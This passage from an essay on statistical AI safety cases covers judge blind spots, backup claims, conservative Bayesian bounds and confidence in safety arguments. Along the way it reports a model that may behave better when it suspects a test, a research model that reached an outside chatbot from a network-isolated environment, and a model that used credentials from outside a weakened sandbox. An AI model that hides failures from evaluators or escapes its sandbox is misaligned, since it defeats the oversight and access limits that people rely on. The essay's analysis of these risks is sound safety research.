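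Finding 29 suitable failures is hard because they have to resemble the failures this network would produce in use, and a network that has never failed in testing provides no examples. A judge might catch every bomb recipe in plain English but miss the same recipe in code, or miss a subtle security hole in a program that looks correct. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge. In that case c could be close to zero for the failures that matter most, and importance sampling would only produce more of the failures that the judge already recognizes.

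Missed failures are more dangerous for a safety claim than false alarms. A developer notices false alarms and has good reason to investigate them because they make the network look bad, but has less reason to look for missed failures, which make it look good.

### Models that recognize a test

A network might also behave differently because it detects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

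Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. But suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails with probability r otherwise. If it suspects a test in a share s of test cases and never in real use, then

failure probability in testing = (1 − s) × r, and failure probability in use = r.

With s = 0.96, failures are 25 times more common in use than in testing, so a test bound of 10⁻⁶ supports a bound of only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in use. If s is 1, every test is clean whatever r is, and neither a bound nor an estimate gives any information about failures in use. The model could also treat some real users' requests as tests, which would reduce the difference between the failure rates in testing and in use.

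The model can distinguish a test from real use only by something in its input, so this is a form of distribution shift. The factor of 25 is a value of L that depends on what the model detects. One response is to test on material from real use. OpenAI does something like this before it lets employees use a new model outside its isolated research systems. One of its tests replays work records from Codex, its programming assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A replay removes many of the signs of an artificial test. But once the model does something that is not in the record, the tester has to invent the rest of the session, and the model might detect that.

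### The arithmetic of doubt

A tester can rarely prove that the distribution, the judge and the model's behaviour are all as assumed, but can include the remaining doubt in the calculation. Suppose the failure probability has an upper bound b of 10⁻⁷ if the assumptions hold, and there is a probability x of 1% that they don't. By the earlier limit, b + x − bx, the probability that the next use fails could be as high as about 0.01, which is 100,000 times b.

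Now suppose separate evidence shows that p is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the assumptions fail. The limit becomes

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The second claim is a thousand times weaker than the first, but adding it improves the result by a factor of about 9,000. Strigini called this kind of fallback a "backup claim" in a June 2025 talk to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of researchers on dependable computing. His example used the same two numbers, with a main claim of 10⁻⁷ and a backup claim of 10⁻⁴. He observed that safety analyses often contain the material for a backup claim, but it goes unused. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certainly true, but regulators like to see it anyway, and Strigini argued that they are right.

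Lowering b from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰ would only reduce the total to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, while lowering the backup claim to 10⁻⁵ would reduce it to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The calculation treats both limits as certain within their own conditions. If there is a 5% chance that the backup claim is also wrong, and nothing else limits p, the total rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so a backup limit that holds with only 95% confidence is not enough. Confidence in b must also exceed 95%, but raising it takes relatively few extra samples.

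A backup claim also has to hold when the main claim fails. If both rely on the same judge, a type of failure that the judge can't detect invalidates both. Evidence from human reviewers, or from limits on what the system can do, would be more independent.

### How much doubt is reasonable

The 1% is an assumption. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not cause a disaster, and splits the probability of disaster in the same way, according to whether the safety argument is sound. An earlier safety argument, for the RHIC accelerator, contained a significant flaw that experts missed at the time. The paper considers it very bold to put the chance of a serious error in the newer argument much below 10⁻³, but grants 10⁻⁴ for the sake of argument.

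Keeping the daily risk of a catastrophe below 0.1% requires a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹³ per message. Even a doubt of 10⁻⁴ is too much for that limit unless the backup claim is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ or lower. Few people would claim less doubt about how a language model's users behave than about a physics calculation.

The paper calls the probability of disaster given a flawed argument the hardest part to estimate. Setting it to 1 is usually far too pessimistic, because a flawed argument doesn't make a disaster likely. Strigini gives a milder example with made-up numbers. If 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and 10% prove much worse, at 10⁻², then a passenger on a new model faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³.

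Safe operation reduces the doubt. The table applies the conservative Bayesian method to the example with b = 10⁻⁷ and 1% doubt, and shows the worst-case chance of a failure on the next use:

| Uses so far without a failure | No backup claim | Backup claim of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

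The backup claim helps most at the start. After 10,000 uses without a failure it makes no difference, because if p were well above 10⁻⁴, a failure would probably have occurred by then. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) likewise conclude in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* that evidence for even modest levels of safety improves the bounds during early operation.

These uses are more informative than test samples because they come from the real distribution and aren't tests that the model could recognize. They don't solve the judge's problem, since a failure that nobody notices looks like a success. The distribution can also change later, for example when a jailbreak spreads.

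In a recent incident at OpenAI, a second layer of protection worked after the first had failed. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, a research model exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot, although its training environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. A safety case that relies on monitoring as a backup would need an upper bound on the probability of serious harm before someone stops the model.

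### What AI safety cases state

Early proposals for AI safety cases allowed for a number but did not show how to obtain it. Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% threshold as an example in 2024, but a developer still has to show that a system meets it. Their definition of a safety case, as quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, requires a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting, so a change in how people use the system can invalidate the claim.

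In the later paper *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat confidence in an argument as the probability that it adequately supports its claim. They examine the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They compare confidence to the track record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes the forecasting process, and the forecast itself may contain another probability.

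A developer can therefore weaken a claim to have more confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of the two probabilities, but do not specify the function. The limit b + x − bx gives a cautious version.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each part of an argument needs, using a fragment of a safety case with seven components that must all hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needs about 99.3%. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%, and adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. To reduce the total doubt to the 1% in the earlier example, each component would need about 99.86%.

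They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more components. They note that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several different arguments for the same claim might leave less doubt. If two arguments each left 10% doubt and their errors were independent, only 1% would remain, but independence is hard to establish, as it is for backup claims.

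To estimate the confidence in each component, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and then revises them, with language models as the experts. They value it because other people can repeat it and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and language models with similar training may overlook the same problem. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) has since presented a new method for the same task, based on the framework that Barrett and colleagues used.

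Developers have started to use the language of safety cases for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

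OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company uses several layers of defence to protect models from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The newspaper also reports a 35-second limit for stopping a research model's output after an order to halt. A fast stop can limit the damage from a failure, but the 35 seconds is neither an estimate of p nor a bound on it.

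In November 2026 Anthropic gave the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 a verbal rating of "low", according to the news site Help Net Security. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. This sample frequency is a point estimate for those test conditions. To derive a failure probability for ordinary use, a safety case would also need an estimate of how often the model meets a similar weakness there.
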